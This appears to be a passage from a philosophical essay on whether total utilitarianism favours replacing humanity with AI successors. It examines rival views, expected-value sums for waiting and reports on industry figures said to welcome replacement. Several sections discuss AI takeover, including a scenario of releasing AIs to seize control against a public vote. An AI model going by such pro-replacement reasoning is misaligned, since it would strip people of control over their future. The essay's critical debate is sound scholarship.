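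The first reply works only because Fanciullo compares survival with extinction alone. A value that disappeared when lives turned bad could still be worth 20,000 points while they were good, which would matter a great deal in a choice between Continue and Gradual replacement. The value could also fade gradually as lives got worse, which would avoid the strange result that all 20,000 points vanish when one person's life falls from 1 to −1. As for the missing cut-off, few moral views can be that precise. For example, utilitarians can't say exactly how many chicken points equal one human point, but we don't conclude from this that chickens don't matter.

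I think a more serious difficulty for Frick is how few people it takes to preserve humanity, if flourishing doesn't require large numbers.

Nine million humans would be enough to carry on many arts, languages and traditions, and giving them 0.01% of the resources lowers the future sum by just over one point. So a modest final value of humanity's existence supports keeping a small human population rather than Continue. That value also belongs to humanity, not to any particular person. If it is more than about 300 points, a future in which someone kills nearly everyone but leaves nine million people to carry on is better than one in which everyone lives a full life and has no children. Frick would have to appeal to something other than this value to condemn the killing.

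A defender could also refuse to put humanity's value into a sum. Hong mentions work by G. A. Cohen and others on reasons to keep valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them. For example, someone might keep an old cathedral even if its stones and site could be used for a slightly better one. Someone with this attitude would deny step 3 and so block both kinds of replacement. Utilitarians can reply that neither cathedral would have any welfare, whereas each of humanity's successors would have a life worth living, and that we wouldn't normally keep a cathedral if doing so prevented billions of good lives.

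### Handing the value on

Lavazza and Vilaça also think humanity has intrinsic value, but they trace it to our being sentient, conscious and rational. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that a thing's importance depends on its share of the value around it. If nothing beyond the Earth has value, and humans matter more than other animals, then we are the most significant thing in the cosmos, and our disappearance might leave very little of value anywhere.

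Frick's argument gives a good reason not to let the universe go empty, but it is a weak defence against replacing humanity. Our successors could also be sentient, conscious and rational, perhaps more so than we are. If those properties are what make humanity valuable, such successors would preserve that value, and more of them might increase it. Frick can reply that humanity is valuable as a particular thing with a particular history, as an original painting is.

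Lavazza and Vilaça want successors only as a fallback, and they think that even unconscious ones would save part of what we would otherwise lose. Such machines could continue to acquire knowledge and treat each other well. They might also restart life from chemical components and guide its evolution towards beings like us. A utilitarian can agree that this last possibility has value. If unconscious machines had a 1% chance of bringing back 90 billion humans with a welfare of 60 each, they would add 54 points to the 600 of Empty extinction.

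In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that this plan accepts extinction too quickly, and that we might do better to spend the effort preventing it. For example, artificial successors strong enough to defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence could presumably have defended us too. He allows that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for failure.

Erler also distinguishes "malignant" extinction from a "benign" kind, in which humanity disappears but its members survive by becoming something else. If people now alive could become successors and live on at a welfare level of 80, no one would die early. Someone who cares about persons and not about species would have little to object to, as long as those people agreed to the change and really did survive it.

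### Whom extinction wrongs

People usually object to Violent replacement because of its victims, not because of the loss of the species. A right against being killed is a claim that each person has against everyone else, and it holds even when a killing would make the world better. It therefore blocks step 3 for Violent replacement, even if step 2 is true. Similar rights rule out forced versions of Gradual replacement, such as sterilising people against their will. But nobody's rights are violated if everybody freely decides not to have children.

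Utilitarians can ask defenders of rights how strong these rights are. Many people think it would be permissible to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million, and McMahan's constraint against killing also gives way in extreme circumstances. A gain of 10,300 might then seem large enough to override a right. Defenders can answer that saving people is different from creating them. In the first case, a million people will die unless we act, while successors who are never created don't die and have no claim on us. A right might therefore give way when that is the only way to save lives, but not when the aim is to create new ones. A total utilitarian will reject this distinction because of their theory of population, not because the idea of rights makes no sense.

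The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only on the basis of what it would do to individuals, so nobody can object on behalf of the universe. She examines four reasons why causing or allowing extinction might be wrong:

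- *It would prevent many people from ever existing.* Someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to complain.
- *It would end intelligent life, civilisation and progress.* This isn't a loss to any individual, except so far as it affects people who are alive to care about it.
- *It could cause pain and early death.* Each victim can object to this.
- *It could cause despair.* People who know that nobody will come after them may lose their sense of purpose, and they can object to that too.

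Only the last two can make extinction wrong, and both depend on effects on people who exist. Violent replacement is clearly wrong on this account. Neither Gradual replacement nor Empty extinction is wrong if people choose it freely and it doesn't make their lives worse. A childless last generation would normally face a hard old age, with no younger people to look after them. Successors could look after them instead, so present people have less reason to object to replacement than to an empty world.

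So a contractualist can allow a chosen and peaceful Empty extinction that a total utilitarian would condemn for losing 5,400. But Finneron-Burns is giving an account of wrongness, so she can accept that extinction would lose something good without wronging anyone. The utilitarian will ask whether that is enough. Most of us think the inhabitants of the earlier paradise make a terrible mistake when they stop having children to prevent a single headache, and that mistake is hard to explain if we consider only the people who exist.

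According to Fanciullo, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that past generations made great sacrifices for the future, and that we would wrong them if we made those sacrifices pointless by going extinct. This argument would count against a peaceful extinction too. It seems less persuasive if successors follow us, because a scientist who gave up her health to advance human knowledge might be happy for machines to build on her work, though someone who died defending her grandchildren's country might not be happy with such successors.

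### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams, a lifelong critic of utilitarianism, argues in his essay *The Human Prejudice* that we may care especially about humans without showing that they are important to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything is important. He thinks that being human is a good reason to help a person in trouble, and that we don't need to back it up with some further property, such as intelligence.

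Williams imagines powerful aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and who conclude after careful study that the world would be better without us. A consistent utilitarian who agreed with their calculations would have to help them. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" In effect, he accepts that the aliens' sum may be right but denies that it settles what humans should do. This blocks step 3 for both kinds of replacement, as long as we don't want to be replaced.

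The obvious reply is that people have asked the same question to defend terrible things. Singer and other critics call it *speciesism* to give less weight to someone's interests just because of their species, and they compare it to racism. Barnett makes a similar charge against those who want to slow AI down, and in *A reflection on the posts I have written* he questions whether the survival of our species should be the top priority.

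*Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tests the charge with another alien invasion. We intercept messages showing that an advanced and presumably conscious species plans to kill every human and take the Earth's resources. Nearly everyone would fight back if they could. The post discusses whether this is speciesist, and points out that it would be very odd to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans.

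It would be odd, but this doesn't show that loyalty to one's own kind is a good reason. The aliens and the colonists are aggressors, so even a neutral observer from a third planet ought to side with their victims. Suppose instead that we arrive at a planet of peaceful, less advanced aliens and could live there very comfortably if we killed them. If being on the human side were enough, we should kill them. Most people think we shouldn't, so loyalty can't justify violating the rights of outsiders.

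That still leaves room for a more limited kind of partiality. Parents may spend their money on their own children even when it would do more good elsewhere, but they may not steal from other people's children. Refusing to create successors is more like spending on one's own children, because the successors don't exist yet and so nothing is taken from them. Racism, by contrast, harms people who already exist. Once successors existed and had needs of their own, a preference for humans would be much harder to defend and would look a lot more like ordinary discrimination.

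Panickssery's argument in *Why I am not a successionist* depends on the comparison with families. In reply to a comment, she explains that it would be strange to tell other people to prefer *her* family to their own. She does expect people to share a wish to be allowed to prefer their own families and a wish for their species to exist.

Another commenter objects that we should resist many of our inborn preferences, such as his own strong urge to hurt people who oppose him. Having a preference doesn't amount to endorsing it. Panickssery can answer that she does endorse this one after thinking about it, and that acting on it needn't hurt anybody. But one weakness in the comparison with families is that we share our lives with our relatives, while most humans are strangers to us. We mainly share a resemblance and some distant ancestors with them, and a racist could say the same about members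 of his own race.

It is also unclear who belongs to our own kind. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whom "us" refers to in warnings that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include AI systems. Panickssery might accept a future in which someone copied her family accurately into a computer, ran many generations of their descendants at high speed, and let the last of them repopulate the world. She would want each generation to live a full and real life, because she values her children for themselves and not just for the grandchildren they might produce. So she cares about descent and each generation's endorsement of the next, and doesn't insist on biology. Someone who thought of AI systems as our descendants could share her principles and welcome the replacement she opposes.

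### Welfare weighted by connection

*Eigenism* offers a way to favour those close to us without mentioning species. Each agent adds up everyone's welfare, but multiplies each person's share by that person's *connectedness* to the agent:

*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*).

Here *w*(*i*) is the welfare of individual *i*, and *c*(*i*) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the agent's identity *i* carries, including memories, values, relationships and projects. An egoist sets *c* to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it to 1 for everyone. With values in between, a parent can be right to save her own child from a fire instead of two strangers, if all three have the same amount of welfare at stake and *c* is more than twice as high for the child as for each stranger.

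A community can have an identity too, made up of its laws, history and shared habits. *Eigenism* asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than ours. A utilitarian would have to say yes if the computer's bliss exceeded the residents' loss, but an eigenist says no, because the mayor holds the office in trust for a community that the computer has no connection to.

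To measure connectedness, *Eigenism* treats an identity as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it. A memory that only one friend shares adds a lot to that friend's score, while a fact that everybody knows adds almost nothing to anyone's. If the pieces are independent, the scores can't add up to more than 1, so *S* behaves like a weighted average, and adding successors doesn't by itself make a future better.

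Suppose half of our community's identity consists of public things, such as language and science, that successors could learn from our records, and the other half consists of private ties that only humans have. If humans continue at a welfare level of 60 and keep both halves, the score is 60. If successors at a level of 80 replace us, they keep only the public half, and the score is 40, whether there are 200 billion of them or 200 trillion. If humans and 200 billion successors coexist, the score is about 67, because both groups share the public half and the successors raise its average welfare. But ten trillion successors at a level of 1 would lower the score to about 31, even if all the humans remained.

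So an eigenist denies step 3 and would oppose replacement by strangers, whether violent or gradual. That objection would no longer hold if the successors carried more than three-quarters of our identity, because their higher welfare would make up for the rest. The threshold could easily be lower, since our own descendants will forget things too. If our descendants kept only 80% of today's identity, the threshold would fall to 60%.

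The formula also gives successors unconnected to us no reason to spare us, because they would weigh welfare by its connection to themselves. *Eigenism* accepts this and proposes building AI systems that share long private histories with particular people, and restricting the systems' autonomy until they have become part of society.

A utilitarian can object that connectedness has little to do with how much a person's suffering matters. Someone with few friends and ordinary opinions carries little that is unique, so the formula counts her pain for less to her community than a popular eccentric's. *Eigenism* replies that her score is low but not zero, so a great enough need can still make up for it, and that a good society would draw lonely people back in. But it seems wrong that she should have to be in more pain than the eccentric to get the same attention. The formula avoids speciesism by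 favouring people who are connected to us in other ways, and some of those connections seem no better than species as a reason to ignore pain.

### What people think of extinction

The conviction that human extinction would be a special kind of disaster supports many of these replies. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested how widely people share this conviction, using 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students.

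The researchers adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants considered a future with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Participants then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second futures or between the second and third. Those who chose the difference between the second and third counted as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Different groups received different versions of the question.

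| Version given to the British public | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | about 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | about 44% |
| Catastrophe sterilises humans but doesn't kill them | about 47% |
| Survivors of the smaller catastrophe go on to a very good future | about 77% |

Reminding participants of the long-term consequences, without promising a very good future, also raised the figure. Parfit had predicted that most people would disagree with him, and in the basic version they did.

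However, this doesn't show that most people are indifferent to future generations. About twice as many participants found extinction uniquely bad in the sterilisation version, where just as many future people are lost as in the basic version but nobody dies early. The researchers think that people concentrate on the deaths in the basic version. Most of those deaths are in the first 80%, so that looks like the greater part of the disaster.

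The results cast some doubt on arguments that rely on a shared sense that humanity is irreplaceable. If people gave a lot of weight to humanity's existence for its own sake, we might expect more of them to find the last 20% of deaths worse than the first 80%, whatever the survivors' future was like. Instead, describing that future as very good changed their answers the most. This fits a concern for future welfare, as total utilitarians would expect, but also Frick's view that humanity should survive in a flourishing state.

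An intuition is better evidence when it survives changes to the case that shouldn't matter. The judgement in the basic version does poorly by this standard, since many people switched sides when the same future was lost in a different way. We can also often explain an intuition without supposing it is true. Evolution would have favoured loyalty to one's own group whether or not it was justified, so the strength of Williams's appeal to our side is weak evidence that he was right. But this kind of explanation doesn't show that he was wrong, and utilitarians rely on intuitions too, including the conviction that pain is equally bad no matter who feels it.

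None of the versions included successors. The sterilisation version comes closest to Gradual replacement, because people live out their lives and have no children, but it leaves the world empty of people. Participants who found that uniquely bad might have been thinking of the happiness that nobody would enjoy or of the end of humanity. Successors could supply the happiness, but humanity would still end.

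## Whether a utilitarian should act on the argument

A total utilitarian who finds none of these replies convincing still has to decide what to do. Nobody choosing between humans and successors would know the results in advance.

Suppose a doctor has three drugs for a patient. The first will partly relieve his illness. Of the other two, one will cure him and one will kill him, but she can't tell which. Given all the facts, the right act is to give him the cure, but she should give him the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one. Knutsson says his comparison of utilitarian theories depends little on whether we define them by actual or expected results, but the distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to end humanity.

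### If the successors might feel nothing

Suppose our only doubt in the running example is whether the successors would have any welfare, and let *p* be the probability that they would. The present generation contributes 600 either way, so the expected value of Gradual replacement, weighted by these odds, is

600 + 16,000*p*.

Continue is worth 6,000, so replacement is better only if *p* is above 33.75%. At 50%, replacement is worth 8,600. A total utilitarian therefore can't dismiss replacement just because nobody knows whether machines can be conscious. They would have to think the odds against machine consciousness were at least about two to one. Even killing living people requires only slightly more confidence, since Violent replacement beats Continue once *p* is above about 35.6%.

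The possibility that successors would suffer matters more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their lives would be at 80, a 30% chance that they would feel nothing, and a 20% chance that their lives would be at −80. Gradual replacement is then worth 600 + 8,000 − 3,200 = 5,400, which is less than the value of Continue.

### Waiting for an answer

So far, the choice has been between replacing humanity now and never doing so. But we could also wait, and replace ourselves later if we discover that the machines would flourish. If we replace ourselves now and the machines turn out to feel nothing, no humans will remain to correct the mistake.

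A utilitarian could therefore wait until someone settles whether the successors would have welfare, and favour replacement only if they would. Suppose waiting reduces the successors' value by 1%, because they start later. If they would have welfare, the total is 600 + 15,840 = 16,440. If they wouldn't, humanity continues and the total is 6,000. At *p* = 50%, waiting has an expected value of 11,220, compared with 8,600 for replacing humanity now. Like the doctor's first drug, waiting appeals only to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

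| Chance that successors have welfare | Continue | Replace now | Wait, at a cost of 1% | Highest cost at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 2,200 | 7,044 | 66% |
| 50% | 6,000 | 8,600 | 11,220 | 34% |
| 90% | 6,000 | 15,000 | 15,396 | 3.75% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 16,440 | 16,336 | 0.34% |

If waiting means losing 1% of the future, it is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 97%. The real loss might be far smaller. In Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed, a delay of ten million years uses up 1% of a billion-year future, so a thousand years of research would use up a millionth of it. With a loss that small, a total utilitarian should wait unless they are more than about 99.9997% sure that the successors would have welfare.

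The research doesn't have to be very reliable. If *p* = 50% and waiting loses 1%, waiting is still better than replacing humanity now even if the research gives the wrong answer just under a third of the time. Waiting is also better even if the research has only a 4% chance of producing an answer, because a utilitarian who learned nothing could still choose replacement later and would have lost very little.

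However, if they became convinced that further research would not help, they would have no reason to wait, and at 50% the sum would favour replacement. Waiting would also be a mistake if something else were likely enough to destroy humanity first and leave nobody behind. In the example, that chance would have to be about 25%. Until one of these conditions holds, a total utilitarian has a strong reason to postpone replacing humanity, but that reason disappears if the answer is yes.

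### Whether killing everyone would ever be the best act

Critics of utilitarianism have long used cases of killing on a smaller scale, such as a doctor who could kill one patient and give her organs to five others, or a sheriff who could prevent riots by framing and executing an innocent person. Utilitarians often reply that such acts would rarely have the best results in real life. Knutsson considers whether this and similar replies also work when the victims are everyone alive.

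Violence might go wrong, for example. With five billion extra successors, Violent replacement was worth 16,700, compared with 16,600 for gradual, peaceful replacement. If violence adds even a 1% chance that no successors will exist, its expected value falls to 16,536, and the peaceful route is better. Knutsson finds it plausible that total utilitarians should favour a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI for this sort of reason, since a failure could prevent vast amounts of well-being or even create vast amounts of suffering. But he thinks one can still argue that somebody will someday be so confident of success that killing everyone would be their best option. The risk of failure is also a much weaker reason against violence if there is no peaceful route to replacement. Violent replacement, even without the extra successors, would then have a higher expected value than Continue unless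 the chance of failure was above 64%.

Utilitarians also have to live with people who don't share their values. Knutsson says they have strong tactical reasons to compromise, partly because this makes them more likely to achieve at least their most important goals. Suppose the two sides in the running example could divide the future's resources equally between humans and successors. The total would be 600 + 2,700 + 8,000 = 11,300. If the utilitarians fought for everything, they would get 16,600 if they won and 6,000 if they lost. Even if the fighting did no damage, they would need more than a 50% chance of winning to justify it. If their opponents would settle for 1% of the resources, the total under the compromise would be 16,494, and the utilitarians would need more than a 99% chance of winning to justify a fight. A strict utilitarian could therefore support a division like Shulman and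 Bostrom's 99.99% to 0.01% if trying to get the last 0.01% would put the rest at risk.

This reason for restraint applies only while other people have some power. A ruler who could safely ignore everyone else would gain nothing by compromising with them.

Knutsson describes a more speculative argument that might give even this ruler a reason not to kill everyone. It relies on a decision theory that counts what an act is evidence for, as well as what it causes. In a large enough universe, many similar agents probably face similar choices, and some will have values the ruler disapproves of. If the ruler kills everyone for the sake of total welfare, that is some evidence that these agents will also override everyone else to get what they want. One choice may be only weak evidence, but with enough such agents and high enough stakes, it could make the killing look worse overall. This seems like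 flimsy protection for ten billion people, though, because it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on beings that nobody has ever observed.

### Keeping to firm rules

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian philosopher, proposed a *two-level* view in 1981. At one level, the utilitarian test determines which acts are right. At the level of everyday decisions, people usually get better results by following firm rules and developing a good character than by calculating, because they rarely have the time or information to calculate well and are inclined to cheat in their own favour. A person with the right habits wouldn't kill everyone, even if a calculation seemed to show that it was right.

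A rule like this can be worth keeping even if it sometimes prevents the best act. Suppose only one in ten leaders who become convinced that Violent replacement would be best is right, and the others would replace us with machines that feel nothing. If they all act, the average result is 1,600 + 300 = 1,900, compared with 6,000 if they all follow the rule. The rule gives better results on average if fewer than about 36% of them are right.

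Knutsson isn't satisfied with Hare's reply, for three reasons:

- *It leaves the test for right acts as it was.* If killing everyone had the best results, it would still be right, whether or not a person with good habits could bring themselves to do it.
- *The best habits differ from person to person.* If killing everyone would be right, it would probably be best for somebody, such as a president or the head of a company, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances.
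- *Utilitarians may sometimes calculate.* If they ever should, a choice with such enormous stakes is an obvious occasion.

Knutsson's last two reasons are less convincing than the first. High stakes also make mistakes worse, and someone with the power to replace humanity might be especially bad at judging whether to use it. Knutsson mentions the reply that people can often sense when someone is willing to kill them all, which would make it harder for that person to do any good.

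His first reason seems correct, and it also applies to the points about risk and cooperation. They can show that killing everyone wouldn't have the best results, but not that it would be wrong even if it did. Someone who thinks the killing would wrong its victims won't be much reassured that utilitarians would refrain because the plan might fail or other people would fight back.

### Doubts about the theory itself

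A person can also be unsure whether total utilitarianism is true. One proposal is to treat moral doubt like doubt about facts, and weight each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be correct.

Suppose someone is 10% confident in total utilitarianism and 90% confident in a theory on which the survival of humanity matters for its own sake. Under total utilitarianism, Gradual replacement scores 10,600 points higher than Continue, or 1,060 points when weighted by 10%. To outweigh this, replacement must score at least 1,178 points lower than Continue under the other theory. With a thousand times as many successors, it would have to score nearly 1.8 million points lower.

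The objection to this method is that the theory with the highest stakes may dominate the decision even if we think it is almost certainly false, a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*. Total utilitarianism could easily dominate because its stakes grow with the number of successors, while the value of humanity's survival, or of a right not to be killed, presumably doesn't.

Weighing moral theories by one's confidence in them doesn't always favour replacing humanity. Someone with a tiny amount of confidence in a theory on which ending humanity is infinitely bad would have to protect humanity, however many successors could replace it. Most people wouldn't want either that theory or one that favours replacement to decide the matter if they thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

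We could also question whether the theories share a scale, since a right not to be killed isn't measured in units of welfare. If we adjusted the scales so that every theory had the same distance between its best and worst options, a theory with 10% of our confidence would have only 10% of the influence. But the result would then depend on which options we included. Alternatively, we could act on whichever theory seems most likely, but someone who was 51% confident in total utilitarianism would then ignore the other 49%. We could also imagine advocates of each theory bargaining, in which case they would probably divide resources between humans and successors.

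Whatever method they choose, people who are unsure about ethics have another reason to wait, because they may come to understand it better. Someone completely certain of total utilitarianism wouldn't have that reason, but such certainty seems hard to justify when every welfarist theory of population has at least one implication that most people find very hard to believe.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

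In September 2026, AI Frontiers published its essay arguing that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion among effective altruists, names its author as Dan Hendrycks, who also wrote *Eigenism*, the theory that the essay recommends instead. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.)

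The essay claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, but it cites no survey. It relies partly on connections between senior staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and the founders of effective altruism, some of whom have shared a house or been married to each other. Such connections may explain how ideas spread, but they don't show what anyone believes. Effective altruists also needn't be utilitarians, since someone can want to do good effectively and still believe in rights.

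The only figures AI Frontiers gives are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of the people who work in AI wouldn't mind if humanity died out, because they expect AI to be morally better than us and to make the universe a better place once we are gone. He estimates that another 5% think we should accept extinction because AI will be fitter for survival. AI Frontiers doesn't explain how he reached these figures.

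AI Frontiers treats Critch's 10% as utilitarians, but his description doesn't mention welfare. Someone could expect a better universe because they think AIs will be morally superior to us in other ways, such as being wiser or more honest. The figure also covers AI professionals in general, so it doesn't show how common the view is among the people who make decisions. People may also be comfortable with an outcome without trying to bring it about.

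Critch was estimating how many people wouldn't mind a disaster, but the figures are easy to confuse with forecasts of one that were in the news at the time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post, people panicked online over AI researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Such forecasts often come from people who want to prevent a disaster.

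Many of those who openly welcome replacement give reasons that have little to do with welfare. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* names Google co-founder Larry Page as a possible supporter because he reportedly called digital life the next step in "cosmic evolution". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry hold much the same view, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

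AI Frontiers distinguishes "accelerationists", who value intelligence and complexity, from utilitarians. It counts the computer scientist Rich Sutton as an accelerationist and quotes him as saying that human extinction would be "OK" if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But a utilitarian could say the same, so we may not be able to tell which theory a person holds even from their own words.

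The technologist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, says that the people who think AI should supplant us are few but hold very influential positions. If he is right, they could matter a lot despite their small number. His remark, like Critch's figures, is an insider's impression. Both are reasonable evidence that some people in the industry favour replacement, but poor evidence of how many do so for utilitarian reasons.

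### When a utilitarian might gamble

AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. Its main worry is that utilitarians would accept a *risk* of extinction for the sake of a much happier future. In its example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Some utilitarians might then release AIs that could take control, fearing that the limits would permanently prevent AIs from flourishing.

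This example is serious because it removes the option of waiting. If humans would never allow successors, a utilitarian who thought *p* was 50% would have to choose between respecting the vote, worth 6,000, and defying it, worth 8,600. But few votes are permanent. If there is a 40% chance that later generations will allow replacement once they know that the successors would have welfare, respecting the vote is worth about 8,090, still less than defying it. At 50%, it is worth 8,610, slightly more. So whether a utilitarian respects the vote could depend on how likely they think later generations are to allow replacement, although the reasons for cooperating and keeping to firm rules would still count against defying it.

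AI Frontiers also cites two writers who seem open to giving AIs control. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, argues for handing it to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than we are to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though AI Frontiers acknowledges that he is comparing AIs with a single human ruler. AIs in control could let humans live, so neither claim amounts to support for human extinction. But humans might be unable to correct a mistake after a handover, so the case for waiting also counts against an early one.

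### What utilitarians say they would accept

Tännsjö is the clearest example of a utilitarian who welcomes replacement. He has apparently never favoured killing people to bring it about, but Knutsson reports that he thinks a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, as long as there are no bad side effects. Tännsjö attributes our reluctance to evolution, which made us recoil from killing people directly by physical force, though he considers the use of force morally irrelevant. This explanation doesn't easily apply to Knutsson's cases, because they don't specify any use of physical force and most people would still be horrified by them.

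A utilitarian might say instead that we can't trust our reactions because we can't imagine so many people or such happy lives. Knutsson replies that we can describe the same choice with fewer beings and ordinary human levels of welfare. If we divide every population in the running example by a billion, someone kills ten people and creates 200 who are somewhat happier, and the killing seems no more acceptable than before.

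Other writers stop short of recommending replacement. Shulman and Bostrom propose their compromise, and Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, still supports alignment for the sake of people now alive. In online discussions of Knutsson's cases, some people accept that it would be right to kill and replace everyone, and at least one would rather give up the intuition against it than give up utilitarianism. Others reject the conclusion, some because they aren't pure utilitarians.

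A sceptic may doubt utilitarians who say they would never act on the argument, since utilitarians judge statements by their results and so could have reason to hide an unpopular view. But honesty usually has good results, especially for people who need others to trust them. And if we treat a utilitarian's denial as a sign of concealment, nothing they say could count in their favour.

### Replies to the essay

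In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter says that effective altruists are, at least outwardly, almost obsessively worried about human extinction. The commenter also lists reasons a utilitarian might want humans to survive and stay in control: AIs may be incapable of welfare, may have negative welfare, or may fail to create a flourishing future. These are all doubts about the facts, so they support waiting, but they would not support keeping humans in control if they proved unfounded.

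Another objection is that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes its implications, which slave owners would have disliked too. The comparison is a good reason not to reject impartiality merely because its implications are unwelcome, but the two cases differ. Freeing slaves helps existing people who are being wronged, whereas replacing humanity sacrifices existing people, or at least their species, for beings nobody has created yet.

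Critics have also attacked Eigenism, the alternative that AI Frontiers recommends. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post that appeared before the essay, argues that because Eigenism divides our concern among identical copies, it implies that killing everyone on Earth wouldn't be bad if a copy of Earth existed elsewhere. If so, Eigenism avoids one argument for ending humanity but allows another, though this one applies only if there is an exact copy of our planet.

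The most practical reply in the discussion is that anyone who wants humanity to have happy successors still has to solve the alignment problem first, because an AI with arbitrary goals won't try to create well-being for humans or for AIs. Another commenter objects that a misaligned AI told to maximise its own well-being might do so very successfully while also wiping us out. That is possible, but a utilitarian who relied on it would be trusting the whole future to an AI that had already failed to do what its makers intended.
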